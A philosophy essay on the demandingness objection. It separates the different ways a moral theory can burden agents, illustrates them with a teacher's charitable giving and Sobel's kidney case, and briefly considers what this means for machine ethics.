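# Is ethics hard? The burden moral theories place on agents, and what it means for machine ethics

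## The different ways in which ethics can be hard

Ethics can seem easy because everyone makes moral decisions every day, usually without having studied the subject. It can also seem hard, because philosophers who have spent their careers on it still disagree about basic cases, nobody has written down its principles in full, and people who are sure what they ought to do often fail to do it. These difficulties are separate, since someone who cannot bring herself to give up a comfort has a different problem from someone who does not know which of two policies will save more lives.

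The difference matters because philosophers use hardness as evidence. The best-known such argument, the demandingness objection, is that a moral theory is false, or less likely to be true, because it requires too much of agents. Whether such an argument succeeds may depend on what the theory requires too much of: sacrifice, willpower, knowledge or thought.

### Moral theories

A moral theory is a general account of which acts are right, which are wrong, and what makes them so. It is larger than a definition of morality, which only identifies what rival theories try to describe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* (2002) calls theories "large and complex things" and says that definitions are not.

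Philosophers build theories partly because their judgments about particular cases are in tension. In a pair of cases Judith Jarvis Thomson described in 1976, most people judge that a surgeon must not cut up one healthy person for organs to save his dying patients, but that the driver of a trolley with failed brakes may steer away from five people and onto a side track where there is one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Theory*, which retells both cases, describes the purpose of theorizing as resolving such tensions in a principled way.

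Three families of theory dominate the discussion. Consequentialism is the view that acts are right or wrong according to the value of their outcomes; in its standard form, only the best available act is right. SMU's *Kinds of Ethical Theories*, a university teaching page, distinguishes direct versions, on which an act's rightness depends on its own outcomes, from indirect ones, on which it depends on the outcomes of something related to the act, such as general acceptance of a rule requiring such acts. The most familiar version is utilitarianism, whose classic proponents, Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, measured outcomes by the balance of pleasure over pain.

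Duty-based ethics, or deontology, is usually associated with Immanuel Kant. On this view, Tanyi explains in *Moral Demands and Ethical Theory*, there are things nobody may do to people, and rights are absolute prohibitions. Some versions are less strict. In 1930, W. D. Ross proposed several duties and held that a stronger duty can override a weaker one, so the agent must judge which is stronger when two conflict.

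Virtue ethics starts from character and holds that the right act is the one a virtuous person would do, meaning someone who has traits such as honesty, courage and justice to the fullest degree. The idea is Aristotle's, and Crisp (2011), in *Ethics*, describes its return in the later twentieth century as a reaction against the perceived excesses of the other two families. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* records a standing objection that the theory offers no clear principle beyond acting as a virtuous person would. That principle is very short and may give little help to a person who is not already virtuous.

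### One salary, five kinds of hardness

In *Une théorie morale peut-elle être cognitivement trop exigeante ?*, Delon distinguishes practical, epistemic and cognitive demands. Practical demands are sacrifices of one's own interests and projects. Epistemic demands come from having to find out and assess the consequences of one's actions. By cognitive demands he mainly means implications of a theory that people find psychologically hard to accept as true, or cannot even imagine being right. A duty to rescue wild animals from predators might be one. This sense of "cognitive" covers obstacles to believing a theory, but leaves out much of the ordinary work of applying one and the possibility that the moral truth is itself complicated. A fuller list has four burdens on the agent, plus complexity as a separate matter.

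In an invented example, a schoolteacher brings home 2,500 pounds a month and is deciding how much to give away. Rent, food and other necessities cost her 1,400 pounds, which leaves 1,100 that she could give.

**Cost** is what an agent loses in well-being, projects or freedom by doing what a theory requires. In Tanyi's formulation, consequentialism requires people to promote good outcomes until doing more would burden them as much as it would benefit others. Suppose, for example, that an extra pound is worth to a person in inverse proportion to their income. A pound then does fifty times as much for someone living on 50 pounds a month as for the teacher, and the gap closes only as her income falls towards theirs. She should stop giving well before their incomes are equal, because she has to stay housed and fit to teach to keep earning. But she would still have to give up the 1,100 pounds,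 and probably some of what she had counted as necessities.

Small demands can add up to one this large. In one example Tanyi uses, a person can spend a pound on chocolate or give it to an unusually effective charity, where even a small gift can help to save a child from a crippling illness. The person should give the pound to the charity and, by the same reasoning, the next pound too. This reasoning can also start without consequentialism. *Demandingness and Arguments from Presupposition* (2018) begins from the premise, shared by most views of morality, that it is wrong not to help a very needy person greatly when doing so requires only an insignificant sacrifice. Because so many people are in need and it is so easy to help them from a distance, this modest premise again raises the prospect of an extremely demanding morality.

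The teacher loses options as well as money. If she must give 1,100 pounds every month, she cannot move to a part-time post she would enjoy more. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler calls this narrowing of permissible options "confinement", and some philosophers count it separately from loss of well-being. Liam Murphy replied, as Tanyi reports, that a large part of confinement is a loss of well-being.

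**Psychological difficulty** is the effort of will that an act takes. It can be great even when the agent gives up little, and it can vary while the amount given up stays the same. Chappell's *Willpower Satisficing* compares two people. One could save many lives by donating a certain portion of her savings, but she has never seriously considered doing anything like it. The other set up a transfer of the same portion while sleepwalking, has half got used to the idea in a dream, and on waking only has to leave the payment alone. Both would give up the same sum, but the first needs far more willpower because she has to act against habit and her picture of herself. The teacher would notice the same contrast between filling in a form to start a monthly deduction and not cancelling one that the payroll office had started by mistake.

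Philosophers disagree about whether this difference is a difference in how *demanding* a requirement is. McElwee (2022), in *Cost and psychological difficulty*, argues that difficulty is a second aspect of demandingness and matters apart from any welfare costs. *How Morality Becomes Demanding* (2018) defends the more traditional view, on which difficulty makes a requirement more demanding only insofar as it leads to further costs. Chappell goes further than McElwee and explores an account that uses difficulty alone. His best evidence is that exercise benefits a lazy person but is still hard for him. A defender of the traditional view could answer that the exercise is unpleasant while it lasts, so it does have a cost. But a lazy person may know that he will feel better even during the exercise and still struggle to begin, and the unpleasantness of that struggle seems too slight to explain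 how burdensome the whole thing feels. The example shows that cost and difficulty are separate quantities, but it does not settle which of them bears on a theory's truth.

Von Kriegstein, in *On Being Difficult*, proposes that another kind of difficulty is a low probability of success. Suppose the teacher vows to give every month for thirty years. Each payment may take little effort, but she may still be unlikely to make every one.

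**Epistemic burden** is the information an agent would need to apply a theory. To find the best use of her money, the teacher would have to know what each charity does with a donation, how many people it helps and by how much, and what would have happened without her. She would also need facts about herself, such as whether she will fall ill and need savings. Since she cannot be certain of any of this, a utilitarian would have her multiply the value of each possible result by its probability, which she would need to know too, and add up the products to get the gift's expected utility. By this measure, a one-in-ten chance of preventing thirty deaths (an expected three) is better than the certainty of preventing two.

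Delon concludes from this that a responsibility to act well brings a responsibility to find out the facts. The teacher may be at fault for not informing herself if the facts were easily accessible, or if someone of average intellectual ability could have learned them without significant sacrifice. He adds that this fault does not directly change the morality of the gift, which depends on its foreseeable consequences.

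**Cognitive burden** is the thinking, attention and memory an agent would need even with full information. If the teacher had complete information about five charities, she could still divide the 1,100 pounds among them and herself in about 153 million ways, using steps of ten pounds. She can avoid comparing them all if each charity's results are independent of the others' and each further gift does a little less good than the last, because she can then put every ten pounds wherever it would do most good at that moment. This shortcut can fail when the charities' work interacts, as when a clinic is of little use until somebody else has paid for a road. Other moral problems are much larger. Delon notes that a utilitarian who counts possible as well as existing beings, including nonhuman ones, faces an astronomical number of interests, and that one may fairly wonder whether human moral capacities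 can process so much.

Ethics can be hard because of the **complexity of the moral truth itself**. What the teacher ought to give may depend on a promise she made to her parents, what her own children can expect of her, whether she has profited from the poverty she could relieve, and whether other people with her pay are giving anything. Each of these may matter more or less depending on the rest. If so, the right answer has many parts, and it would still have them if she had perfect information and unlimited powers of thought. A consequentialist will deny this, holding that the moral principle is simple and that all the complication lies in the world to which people apply it. Thomson's two cases give some reason to doubt the consequentialist picture, though they hardly refute it.

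### How the five come apart

The table lists five rules the teacher might follow. For each one, the last column shows how complex the moral truth about giving would be if that rule were all of it.

| Rule | Cost | Psychological difficulty | Epistemic burden | Cognitive burden | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give in whatever way has the best outcome | Very high | High | Beyond anyone | Beyond anyone | Very low |
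| Give everything above 1,400 pounds a month | High | High | A payslip | One subtraction | Very low |
| Give 25 pounds to the charity that will do most good with it | Low | Low | Very high | Moderate | Low |
| Ring the brother she quarrelled with and offer him 25 pounds | Low | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Give the sum printed beside her circumstances in a table of 10,000 entries that follow no pattern | Depends on the entry | Depends on the entry | Her own circumstances | One look-up | Very high |

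The rule to bring about the best outcome is short, but following it requires a large sacrifice and a calculation no one can do. Replacing it with a fixed threshold of 1,400 pounds removes nearly all the epistemic and cognitive burden but leaves most of the sacrifice. Objecting to the sacrifice is therefore a different complaint against consequentialism from objecting to the calculation, and answering one may not answer the other.

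Cognitive burden and complexity are the easiest pair to confuse, because a longer rule usually takes more thought. It need not, as the table of 10,000 entries shows. Skill can also reduce the thought needed. An experienced nurse may judge very well when to give a patient bad news but be unable to state the rule she follows, if there is one.

The burdens affect one another. Gathering information has a cost, because a weekend spent reading charity evaluations cannot be spent on anything else, and concentrating on the figures takes willpower. Some epistemic burden is therefore cost in another form, but not all of it, because no amount of time or money would tell the teacher what her gift will have led to in a hundred years.

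### Machine ethics and the question of truth

Machine ethics is the study of whether and how to build machines that take moral considerations into account. In *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018) distinguish machines that merely function in an ethically acceptable way, such as a cash machine that does not defraud its users, from machines with a capacity for ethical reasoning, by which they mean processing information to solve ethical problems. They also separate ethical problems from factual ones. For example, whether a given dose of a drug will kill a patient is mostly a factual question, but whether to kill a patient who asks to die, in order to relieve their pain, is an ethical one.

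Their example of a limiting case is a system that watches patients through a camera, infers their blood sugar and offers insulin at a set threshold. Inferring blood sugar from video is a serious factual problem, but the ethical part is trivial because it is a single unambiguous rule. As with the teacher looking for the best charity for her 25 pounds, almost all the difficulty is in finding out the facts.

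Anyone who wants to build a moral theory into a machine needs to know whether the theory's hardness is a reason to think it false or only an obstacle to following it. Engineers may be able to reduce an obstacle, but they cannot make a false theory true. The same question arises for people. Delon quotes two utilitarians, Peter Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek, who insist that saying human psychology makes morality's demands hard to meet is different from saying morality does not make those demands. Their remark concerns psychology, but we can also ask whether the sacrifice, information or thought a theory requires, or its complexity, counts against its truth or only makes it harder to follow. The teacher who cannot work out the best sum to give might conclude either that she has no duty to give it, or that she has the duty and will miss the right sum by an amount she cannot measure.

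## Whether a theory can be rejected for costing the agent too much

The schoolteacher who cannot work out the best sum to give might have a simpler complaint if she learned that, according to consequentialism, she should give 1,100 pounds a month. She might think that no true morality could demand so much of her, and that consequentialism must therefore be false. This is the demandingness objection. In *Defusing the Demandingness Objection*, Braddock (2013) gives it two premises. The first is that a certain moral view demands too much of us, and the second is that any moral view that does so is mistaken. The conclusion is that the view in question is mistaken.

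The argument is valid, and Tedesco (2011), in *Intuitions and the Demands of Consequentialism*, notes that philosophers often treat it as decisive. The difficulty is with the words "too much". If they mean "more than morality really requires", the second premise is trivially true and a consequentialist will reject the first, because she thinks morality does require the 1,100 pounds. To avoid this, the objector needs a way to measure how much a theory demands before settling what morality requires, and some reason to think that morality's demands stay below a certain level on that measure. The usual measure is the cost to the agent.

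White (2017), in *Responsibility and the Demands of Morality*, compares the demandingness objection with the objection that utilitarianism permits serious harm to one person when many others would each gain a little. Critics who make the second objection claim only that the theory gives the wrong answer in that case. Nobody infers from it that a moral theory is worse the more it permits. People who press the demandingness objection usually also think that being very demanding is itself a fault. Sobel, in *Understanding the Demandingness Objection*, calls this the ambitious version. An unambitious objector claims only that our sense of excessive demands is some reason to doubt the theory, and leaves open what is wrong with it.

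### Cases in which morality seems to take too much

In "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972), Peter Singer argues that someone who passes a shallow pond and sees a child drowning in it ought to wade in, even though his clothes will get muddy. Singer explains this judgment by a principle: if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. The principle applies equally to a child dying of a preventable disease in another country, and it applies again after each donation, as long as we can help without a comparable sacrifice. Singer used the pond example to support this very demanding conclusion, but many of his critics treat the conclusion as proof that the principle is wrong.

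Bernard Williams had a different worry about utilitarianism. *Moral Demands and Ethical Theory* quotes his case of Jim, a botanist who arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to let nineteen go if Jim shoots one himself. A utilitarian must tell Jim to shoot. Williams objected less to that answer than to the reasoning behind it, which treats Jim's deepest commitments as just more preferences to add up. He called this an attack on Jim's integrity, meaning the connection between what a person does and the projects he has built his life around. Tanyi points out that any theory might do this to someone, whether or not it demanded much of him, so Williams's complaint is not really about the size of the sacrifice.

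Susan Wolf's "Moral Saints" (1982) describes a person whose every action is as morally good as possible. He has no time to read Victorian novels, play the oboe or improve his backhand, and Wolf thought we have no good reason to want such a life for ourselves or the people we love. She did not conclude that this makes any theory of what morality requires false. One can accept everything she wrote about saints and infer only that being as moral as possible is not always the most sensible aim.

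Sobel's example of Harriet Tubman bears most directly on the burden a theory places on the agent. After escaping from slavery in Maryland, Tubman went back between 13 and 19 times, by Sobel's account, to bring out between 70 and 300 people. A childhood head injury gave her seizures and sudden attacks of sleep. She travelled in winter, when fewer people were about, and after the Fugitive Slave Laws she had to take people all the way to Canada. Yet she could have done more. She might have gone to places that were easier to escape from rather than those where she had family, and she could probably have made another trip. Strict maximizing implies that she acted wrongly whenever she did less than the best she could. Sobel imagines someone earnestly complaining that she gave her own comfort too much weight, and he finds the complaint outrageous. A standard that counts even Tubman as immorally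 selfish seems unfit for human beings.

This judgment is about as secure as moral judgments get, but it only counts against theories that fault Tubman. A theory could require each of us to do a tenth of what she did without faulting her at all, and it would still demand drastic changes to almost every comfortable life. People who raise the demandingness objection generally want to defend those lives too, so they need judgments about much smaller sacrifices, and those judgments are more open to dispute.

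Sobel lists thirteen replies open to consequentialists. Some are practical, such as the reply that people who give up their friends and their rest tend to burn out, so anyone who wants to promote the good should keep both. Others change the theory, for example by requiring people to produce only enough good, perhaps 70 per cent of what they could, or by ranking acts as better and worse without requiring any of them. Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek have argued in effect that we should praise Tubman whatever the theory implies about her acts, since blaming her would put people off morality and do no good. In most of these replies, consequentialists try to show that their theory demands less than it seems to, but they concede that demanding too much would count against it, which Sobel does not concede.

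### Joe's kidney and Sally's life

Sobel's *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection* describes a case in which Joe has two healthy kidneys and could live a decent but reduced life with one. Sally will die unless she gets one of Joe's. Consequentialism requires Joe to give it to her, and many people feel this demands too much of him.

Suppose that losing the kidney would reduce Joe's well-being by 10 units and that dying would reduce Sally's by 40. Under consequentialism, Joe loses 10 and Sally loses nothing. Under a morality that lets Joe keep his kidney, he loses nothing and Sally loses 40. If we object to moral theories because of what people lose under them, Sally has the larger objection, and it is to the morality that was meant to be reasonable. But people who raise the demandingness objection never raise it on her behalf. They must therefore be counting the loss that a theory requires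 Joe to bear and discounting the loss that a theory permits Sally to suffer.

There may be good grounds for treating what a theory requires differently from what it permits. Many philosophers believe that causing harm is morally worse than allowing it, and Sobel suspects that the distinction between requiring and permitting is the same idea applied to theories. But consequentialists deny that either distinction matters in itself, so an objector who relies on the one between requiring and permitting has already rejected consequentialism. Adding that the theory demands too much of Joe does not strengthen the case. Sobel concludes that we should reject consequentialism "independently of the Objection or not at all".

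An objector could answer that a theory's demands are just its requirements, so Sally has no demand to complain about, since the permissive theory requires nothing of her. That is a fair point about the word "demand", but it does not show that the costs we call demands matter more than other costs. If they do not, a theory could be less demanding in this narrow sense while leaving everyone worse off. Sobel also has a case in which limiting the word to requirements seems wrong. Imagine a theory identical to common-sense morality except that anyone may do whatever they like to Joe. It need not require Joe to give up anything, but he can surely object to what it permits others to do to him.

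Liam Murphy, himself a critic of the demandingness objection, defended the narrower count. If someone kindly does more for me than morality requires, I thank her, but I don't count her help in favor of the moral theory that permitted it. Murphy argued that, by the same logic, we should not count harms against a theory that merely permits them. Sobel replies that human motives explain the difference. Most people look after themselves when they are allowed to, so a theory that lets them ignore Sally can be expected to leave her without help, whereas nobody can count on optional generosity. This seems to explain why the two cases look different, but it also shows how hard it is to decide which effects to attribute to a theory without assuming a view about who is responsible for what.

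Other ways of adding up the burdens don't support Joe's objection either. Over a whole lifetime, consequentialism does require far more from the well-off than its rivals do. But if everyone complied with it, average lifetime well-being would be at least as high as under any other theory, since it directs people to do whatever produces the most well-being. Sobel compares a person who objects only to what she must give up to someone who rejects a tax code because the taxes are high, ignoring what she receives. One could also object that consequentialism never allows us time off from its demands, but people who need our help would still go hungry during that time.

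A more radical suggestion comes from contractualism, the view that right principles are those nobody could reasonably reject. Some contractualists compare complaints person by person and don't add small ones together, so nobody has to die to spare millions a headache. This does depart from consequentialism, but it doesn't help Joe, because Sally's complaint alone is bigger than his.

Perhaps we should count only the costs an agent must bring on herself by acting as the theory requires. This would count Joe's cost and not Sally's, as the objector wants. But it also implies that we could make a morality less demanding by no longer requiring Joe to give up his kidney and instead requiring other people to take it from him by force. Joe would still lose the kidney, and hardly anyone would think the new morality an improvement. The proposal would also count the same cost if Joe had freely promised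 Sally the kidney, yet he could hardly complain about a theory that held him to his promise.

### Gains one may not take

In *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, Samuel Scheffler tried to limit how much consequentialism can require agents to sacrifice. He proposed that agents may give their own interests extra weight, multiplying them by a fixed number before comparing them with other people's. Suppose the number is five. If I can keep 10 units for myself or use them to give someone else 40, I may keep them, because my 10 count as 50. If the other person stood to gain 60, I would have to give them up.

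Shelly Kagan noticed that this arithmetic gives the same result however the other person comes to lose. Suppose I could gain 10 units by stealing something from you that is worth 40 to you. My 10 count as 50 again, so I may steal it. The permission meant to let me keep my savings also lets me rob people, which neither Scheffler's consequentialist opponents nor common sense would allow on those terms. Scheffler replied in a later edition that consequentialists can have reasons to stress harms people cause over harms they allow, though not because the difference matters in itself. Sobel was not persuaded that this met the general point. To justify letting people keep what they have without also letting them take from others, one has to argue separately that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and that argument does not rely on the burden on the agent.

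Kagan's point applies well beyond Scheffler. Ordinary morality forbids a person to kill a rich uncle for the inheritance, however badly she needs the money. It forbids Sally to kidnap Joe and have his kidney removed, even though she will die if she obeys. White adds the prohibition on falsely accusing someone of a crime, even when doing so might be a person's best way out of very unhappy circumstances. Few people call these prohibitions too demanding, and those who complain about consequentialism's demands readily accept them. So we object to a heavy burden when the duty is to help, but seldom when it is to refrain from harm, although the burden may be the same or greater.

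A defender of the objection can say that people have a claim not to be harmed but no such claim to be helped, and that no burden on the agent cancels the claim not to be harmed. This may well be true, but then these claims distinguish a tolerable morality from an excessive one, and it is hard to see what considering the agent's burden adds.

The burden on the agent still seems to matter. If Sally needed a pint of Joe's blood, many people would think he ought to give it, even though they think he may keep his kidney. Refusing either would be allowing harm rather than doing it, so that distinction cannot explain why they judge the two cases differently. The obvious explanation is that giving a kidney would burden Joe far more. So in a theory that already treats duties to help as weaker than duties not to harm, the burden on the agent can help determine how far the duties to help extend. But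 it is a poor reason to choose such a theory over consequentialism.

### Doing more because others do less

Murphy thought that people who find the demandingness objection persuasive have noticed a real problem but misdescribed it. Suppose ten teachers could together relieve some suffering for 1,000 pounds a month, or 100 pounds each. If five of them give nothing, a consequentialist will tell the other five to give 200 pounds each, provided the money still does enough good. In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, Murphy called it unfair that these five must pay double because the others have behaved badly. He proposed that no principle of helping should demand more of people merely because others are failing to comply with it. Under that condition, each of the five owes 100 pounds.

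On Murphy's account, the objection has nothing to do with an upper limit on sacrifice. In a world with enough misery, a person's fair share could be enormous even if everybody did their part, and Murphy's condition would not reduce it. His diagnosis is therefore more precise than the usual complaint, but less useful to those who want protection from large demands as such.

White questions the claim that nobody should have to do more than a fair share. He accepts that the five who give have a legitimate grievance, but he thinks it is against the five who do not. The grievance doesn't show that there is anything wrong with the rule for what the givers should do now that the others have defaulted. In a variant of the pond case, two children are drowning and two adults are standing on the bank. One adult walks off. The other pulls out one child and, having done half the work, goes home. We would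 blame the first adult, but we would not think the second had done enough.

Murphy's answer to such complaints was that the children left without help have not been given anyone else's responsibility, so the principle treats them no more unfairly than it treats the adults. White replies that this misses the point, because the children's complaint is that nobody who could easily have helped them was required to. When some people don't do their share, somebody has to bear the loss, and a principle can also be unfair by letting it fall on those who were already badly off, as Murphy's condition does. Murphy is probably right that when a theory seems to demand too much, we partly feel resentment that other people are doing nothing, but this resentment does not settle what we owe.

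### A fixed limit, or one that moves

White poses a dilemma for anyone who thinks there is a limit to what morality can demand. If the limit is fixed, then beyond a certain point it makes no difference how badly off other people are or how many of them one could save, which is hard to believe. If the limit depends on their need, the objection must be that a theory takes too much from us relative to what other people gain, so we have to compare the two. It sounds reasonable to say that morality must sometimes let a person buy new shoes, but less reasonable to say that the shoes matter more than the medicine somebody else needs to stay alive.

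York (2024), in *Moral Demandingness and Modal Demandingness*, distinguishes "cost-based" objections, which appeal to a fixed limit on sacrifice, from "reasons-based" objections, which weigh the sacrifice against the reasons for it. He argues that only the reasons-based kind is tenable. His main example is a village whose members take turns keeping watch at night. The guard's job is to blow a horn if attackers come, which will draw them towards her and may get her killed. Everyone has agreed to this arrangement and is safer for it. When attackers come, the guard plainly has to blow the horn, so common-sense morality can require someone to risk her life.

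A defender of the fixed limit might reply that what matters is how much a principle demands in general, and attacks are so rare that most guards will never need the horn. York responds by supposing that attackers came every few nights. The duty would be just as binding, but it would now be extremely demanding in general as well. Real circumstances can have the same effect, so those of us who find ordinary morality undemanding may only be lucky in where we live. Parents' duty to protect and feed their children is manageable in a rich and peaceful country today, but it was ruinous for many people in the famine that struck northern Europe between 1315 and 1317.

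York argues that we should compare what moral theories demand across all the possible worlds in which they might apply, though it may seem unfair to judge a theory by circumstances that do not obtain. Henry Sidgwick suggested in the nineteenth century that utilitarianism was not very demanding, because a person could do little for distant strangers. Shipping grain to a distant famine took months then, whereas food and medicine can now arrive within days. If a theory's actual demands decided whether it was true, utilitarianism could have been true in Sidgwick's day and become false as transport improved. York adds that nobody can say in how many possible worlds common-sense morality makes extreme demands, since there are presumably infinitely many worlds, so anyone who rejects consequentialism for demanding too much cannot be sure that her own theory doesn't also demand too much.

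This last step is less convincing than the examples. We often compare things over ranges we cannot count, and most people would guess that consequentialism is the more demanding of the two in almost every world. York can grant that, because a theory can be less demanding than consequentialism and still exceed the limit. His argument does not need the infinity of worlds. To keep a fixed limit, a defender must exempt the guard, who agreed to the risk, and the parent, who has a special tie to the child. Those exemptions make how much people must bear depend on why they must bear it.

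Reasons-based objections survive this, and some are good. York mentions a theory that requires a person to donate his eyes to somebody who would get more use from them, and another that requires him to die so that everyone on Earth can have a free latte. In both cases the total benefit could exceed the loss, but requiring the sacrifice still seems wrong. However, anyone who says so must defend a view about how much weight people may give themselves, or about adding up small benefits. A utilitarian will expect that defence, since she also thinks nobody should bear a burden without sufficient reason.

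### Reasons, blame and responsibility

The most promising defence of attending to Joe's losses rather than Sally's starts from the fact that Joe has to act. Fiona Woollard, whom Sobel quotes, suggests that morality should be something we can generally expect reasonable people to choose to comply with. People normally have strong reason to avoid large losses to themselves. If morality must also give them strong reasons to do what it requires, there is a limit to how much it can require them to lose. Sally's death gives her no comparable complaint, because the permissive morality does not require her to do anything she lacks reason to do.

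Sobel accepts that this would meet several of his difficulties if it worked, but he doubts that it does. If a person has reason to do only what serves her own aims, someone who cares for nobody may have no strong reason even to refrain from cruelty, and a code tailored to her reasons would hardly count as morality. If people instead have strong reasons to promote what is objectively good, their reasons may be as demanding as consequentialism. The defence works only if people's reasons are selfish enough to let Joe keep his kidney but not so selfish that they let Sally steal it. Yet Sally would lose her life by complying, which is more than Joe stands to lose. If she has sufficient reason to leave his kidney alone, this must be because there is an especially strong reason not to cause harm, so the defence assumes the distinction it was meant to justify.

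We could also respect the thought behind Woollard's suggestion by saying that morality does require Joe to give the kidney, but that he may have more reason, all things considered, to keep it. This fits what Wolf wrote about saints. Consequentialism could then still be correct about what is right, but we would have to admit that people sometimes have good reason to do wrong. Many philosophers find this unacceptable, because they think that calling an act wrong already implies that there is decisive reason against it.

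According to Brian McElwee, as White reports his view, people have an obligation only if it would be appropriate to blame them for failing to meet it, and whether blame is appropriate depends partly on what human beings generally find it hard to bring themselves to do. In *Demandingness Objections in Ethics* (2017) he uses this idea against both Sobel and Murphy. It explains why Joe's loss is special, since he has to will it, whereas Sally's merely happens to her. White objects that most people also find it very hard to disobey someone in authority, yet we do not conclude that they may carry out evil orders. Much of what we are willing to do also depends on what we already believe we ought to do and on the customs of the place where we grew up, so on McElwee's view a society could lower its obligations by raising its children to be callous.

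Stephen Darwall also ties obligation to accountability, but without relying on how people are usually motivated. According to Sobel, Darwall thinks the worry behind the demandingness objection is that consequentialism requires more than we can reasonably demand of one another. This worry has some force, since we could admire a stranger who gave away a kidney and still think that none of us was entitled to demand it. But we still need to know what it is reasonable to demand, and Sally may think it reasonable to demand a lot.

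White himself proposes that utilitarianism demands too much because it makes us answerable for too much. He calls the loss of well-being a red herring. Being answerable for something means that others may ask us to justify it and may blame us if we cannot. If someone drowns at a beach where nobody was paying attention, we hold the lifeguard responsible for the death, because it was his job to prevent such things or have a good reason for not doing so. We do not hold an ordinary bather responsible in the same way. If utilitarianism is true, however, each of us is always in the lifeguard's position towards all the suffering we could prevent.

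This proposal captures something the cost version leaves out. White describes a woman who hates her job, already gives a good part of her salary to charity and would like to quit to write novels. Even if staying would not make her much less happy, it seems oppressive to make her justify her choice of career by its effects on total human welfare. The proposal also explains why prohibitions on theft and murder do not feel oppressive in the same way, since they make a person answerable only for what she does. But it is very different from the idea that a theory may cost the agent too much, because two theories could require the same sum from the teacher and differ completely in what they made her answerable for. White's view is also close to that of Williams, who rejected utilitarianism for holding us just as responsible for what we fail to prevent as for what we bring about. A consequentialist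 could accept White's description of consequentialism and reply that Joe should have to answer for Sally's death.

### Whether the feeling is evidence

The objectors have so far not given a principle that explains why a true morality cannot require large sacrifices, but they might not need one. We seem to know directly that Joe may keep his kidney and that the teacher may keep some of her 1,100 pounds, and a theory that implies otherwise conflicts with these intuitions. The strength of this argument depends on how far we can trust them.

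In *Care and demandingness*, Joe Carlsmith compares rejecting a moral theory for being too demanding with reasoning about other subjects. Suppose we have been driving for three hours and begin to suspect that we took a wrong turn at the start. It would be absurd to treat the long drive back as evidence that we took the right road. Or suppose someone will lose her legs without a very expensive treatment. It would be a mistake for her to conclude that losing her legs cannot be so bad because otherwise she would have to pay. Acting on the facts or in our own interests is not guaranteed to be easy, and Carlsmith asks why acting morally should be.

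His examples show that a thing does not become less valuable when getting it requires a greater sacrifice. A restaurant that is worth a hundred-mile drive does not get worse if it turns out to be that far away. By the same reasoning, a child's life is worth just as much when saving it requires a large sacrifice. But few people who press the demandingness objection deny this. They think saving the child is just as valuable but stops being *obligatory* when the sacrifice is large enough. An obligation might depend on both the value of an act and the sacrifice it requires, even though the value does not depend on the sacrifice.

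The driver's case also differs because she can learn whether she must turn back only by finding out where she is. If she had a reliable passenger who assured her that she need not turn back, that would be some evidence that she was on the right road. People who trust their moral intuitions think they have evidence of this kind. They think they can see that Joe may keep his kidney without first working out which moral theory is true, and they use that judgment to assess the theories. The comparison with the driver fits objectors who are thinking wishfully, but showing that the objection is always wishful thinking requires an argument against the intuition.

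Carlsmith himself accepts that some conceptions of obligation leave room for a limit. If moral obligations are rather like taxes that a community imposes on its members for their mutual benefit, the rate cannot be so high that hardly anyone will pay. He also notes that utilitarians who call very costly giving obligatory usually do not want people to be punished or shunned for failing to give, as they might want for someone who let a child drown in front of him. Perhaps they are using "obligatory" in a new sense, while our intuitions concern the old one. On the other hand, people who did not know whether they would be rich or poor might well vote for high taxes. And the more a person helps others because she cares about them, rather than to obey a rule that restrains her, the less sense it makes for her to expect a limit. She will want to know what she can achieve and what she would have to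 give up.

One reader commented on the post that the comparison assumes moral facts are there to be discovered, as storms are. Someone who thinks people construct morality for their own purposes need not accept that it "can be any old way". Another reader argued that many groups have tried to recruit people into moralities that would take over their lives, and that most of those groups were wrong. That is a reason to examine a demanding doctrine more carefully than an undemanding one. The same applies outside ethics. A student whose friend urges her to leave college for a start-up should check the figures twice, but if they hold up, the size of the sacrifice is no further reason to doubt them.

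Braddock attacks our intuitions about demandingness but leaves our other moral judgments alone. He argues that the factors known to contribute to these intuitions are unreliable guides to the truth, and that any other causes they might have would probably not make them reliable. He concludes, according to an abstract of the paper, that we are not justified in holding them. Berkey (2016), in *The demandingness of morality*, similarly argues that Scheffler's and Richard Miller's defences of a moderate morality depend on intuitions that we have strong grounds to distrust.

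The feeling that morality cannot take most of a person's income may come from self-interest, since the people who report it are largely people with a lot of income to lose. Sobel raises the possibility that the objection merely protects the privileged, and that even people without privileges have absorbed the idea that the comfortable matter more. The slaveholders of Tubman's Maryland would no doubt have felt that freeing their slaves was too much to ask. Their feeling was sincere but worthless as evidence. The example is not quite fair to the objectors, since slaveholders were inflicting a terrible harm and the teacher is only failing to prevent one, but it shows how easily people mistake their own interests for moral insight.

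The force of this suspicion depends on whether it also undermines the intuitions that support demanding theories. Singer's argument begins from the intuition that we ought to save a child drowning in a pond, for which nobody offers a proof. Critics of demanding theories can fairly ask why that intuition should count when theirs does not. Kagan answers that an intuition can support a position only if there is a good rationale for it. Applied consistently, that rule would also exclude many of the intuitions utilitarians rely on. Braddock's local argument is more careful, because self-interest plausibly distorts our judgments about what we must give up but does not obviously distort our judgment about the child.

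But self-interest cannot be the whole explanation. Even people with no kidney at stake judge that Joe may keep his. Someone who might one day need a transplant could gain from a rule requiring Joe to donate, and may still recoil from it. All these people may be protecting a general arrangement that suits them, but this is a guess about their psychology and would need its own evidence. For now, it seems reasonable to discount the intuition heavily when the person who has it stands to gain, as the teacher does when she considers her own salary, and less when the person does not.

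This leaves Sobel's unambitious version, which his argument about Joe and Sally does not refute. He never denied that the feeling of excessive demands might track a real fault in consequentialism, only that the demands themselves could be that fault. We can find out what the feeling tracks by holding the cost fixed and varying everything else. Suppose Sally needs the kidney because Joe carelessly poisoned her. Giving it would cost him just as much, yet the requirement now seems much less outrageous to many people. This suggests that they were responding, at least partly, to the fact that Joe did not cause Sally's plight in the original case. A consequentialist can then address the specific claim that this fact matters morally.

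The teacher can do the same with her 1,100 pounds. If the amount seems monstrous to her only until she learns that her colleagues are giving as much, her complaint is about fairness, and she should consider Murphy's argument. If she would mind it less if she didn't have to answer for every pound she kept, White may have identified the problem. If her only objection is that the sum is large, she has very little reason to think that the theory is false.

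## What agents cannot do and what they find hard to do

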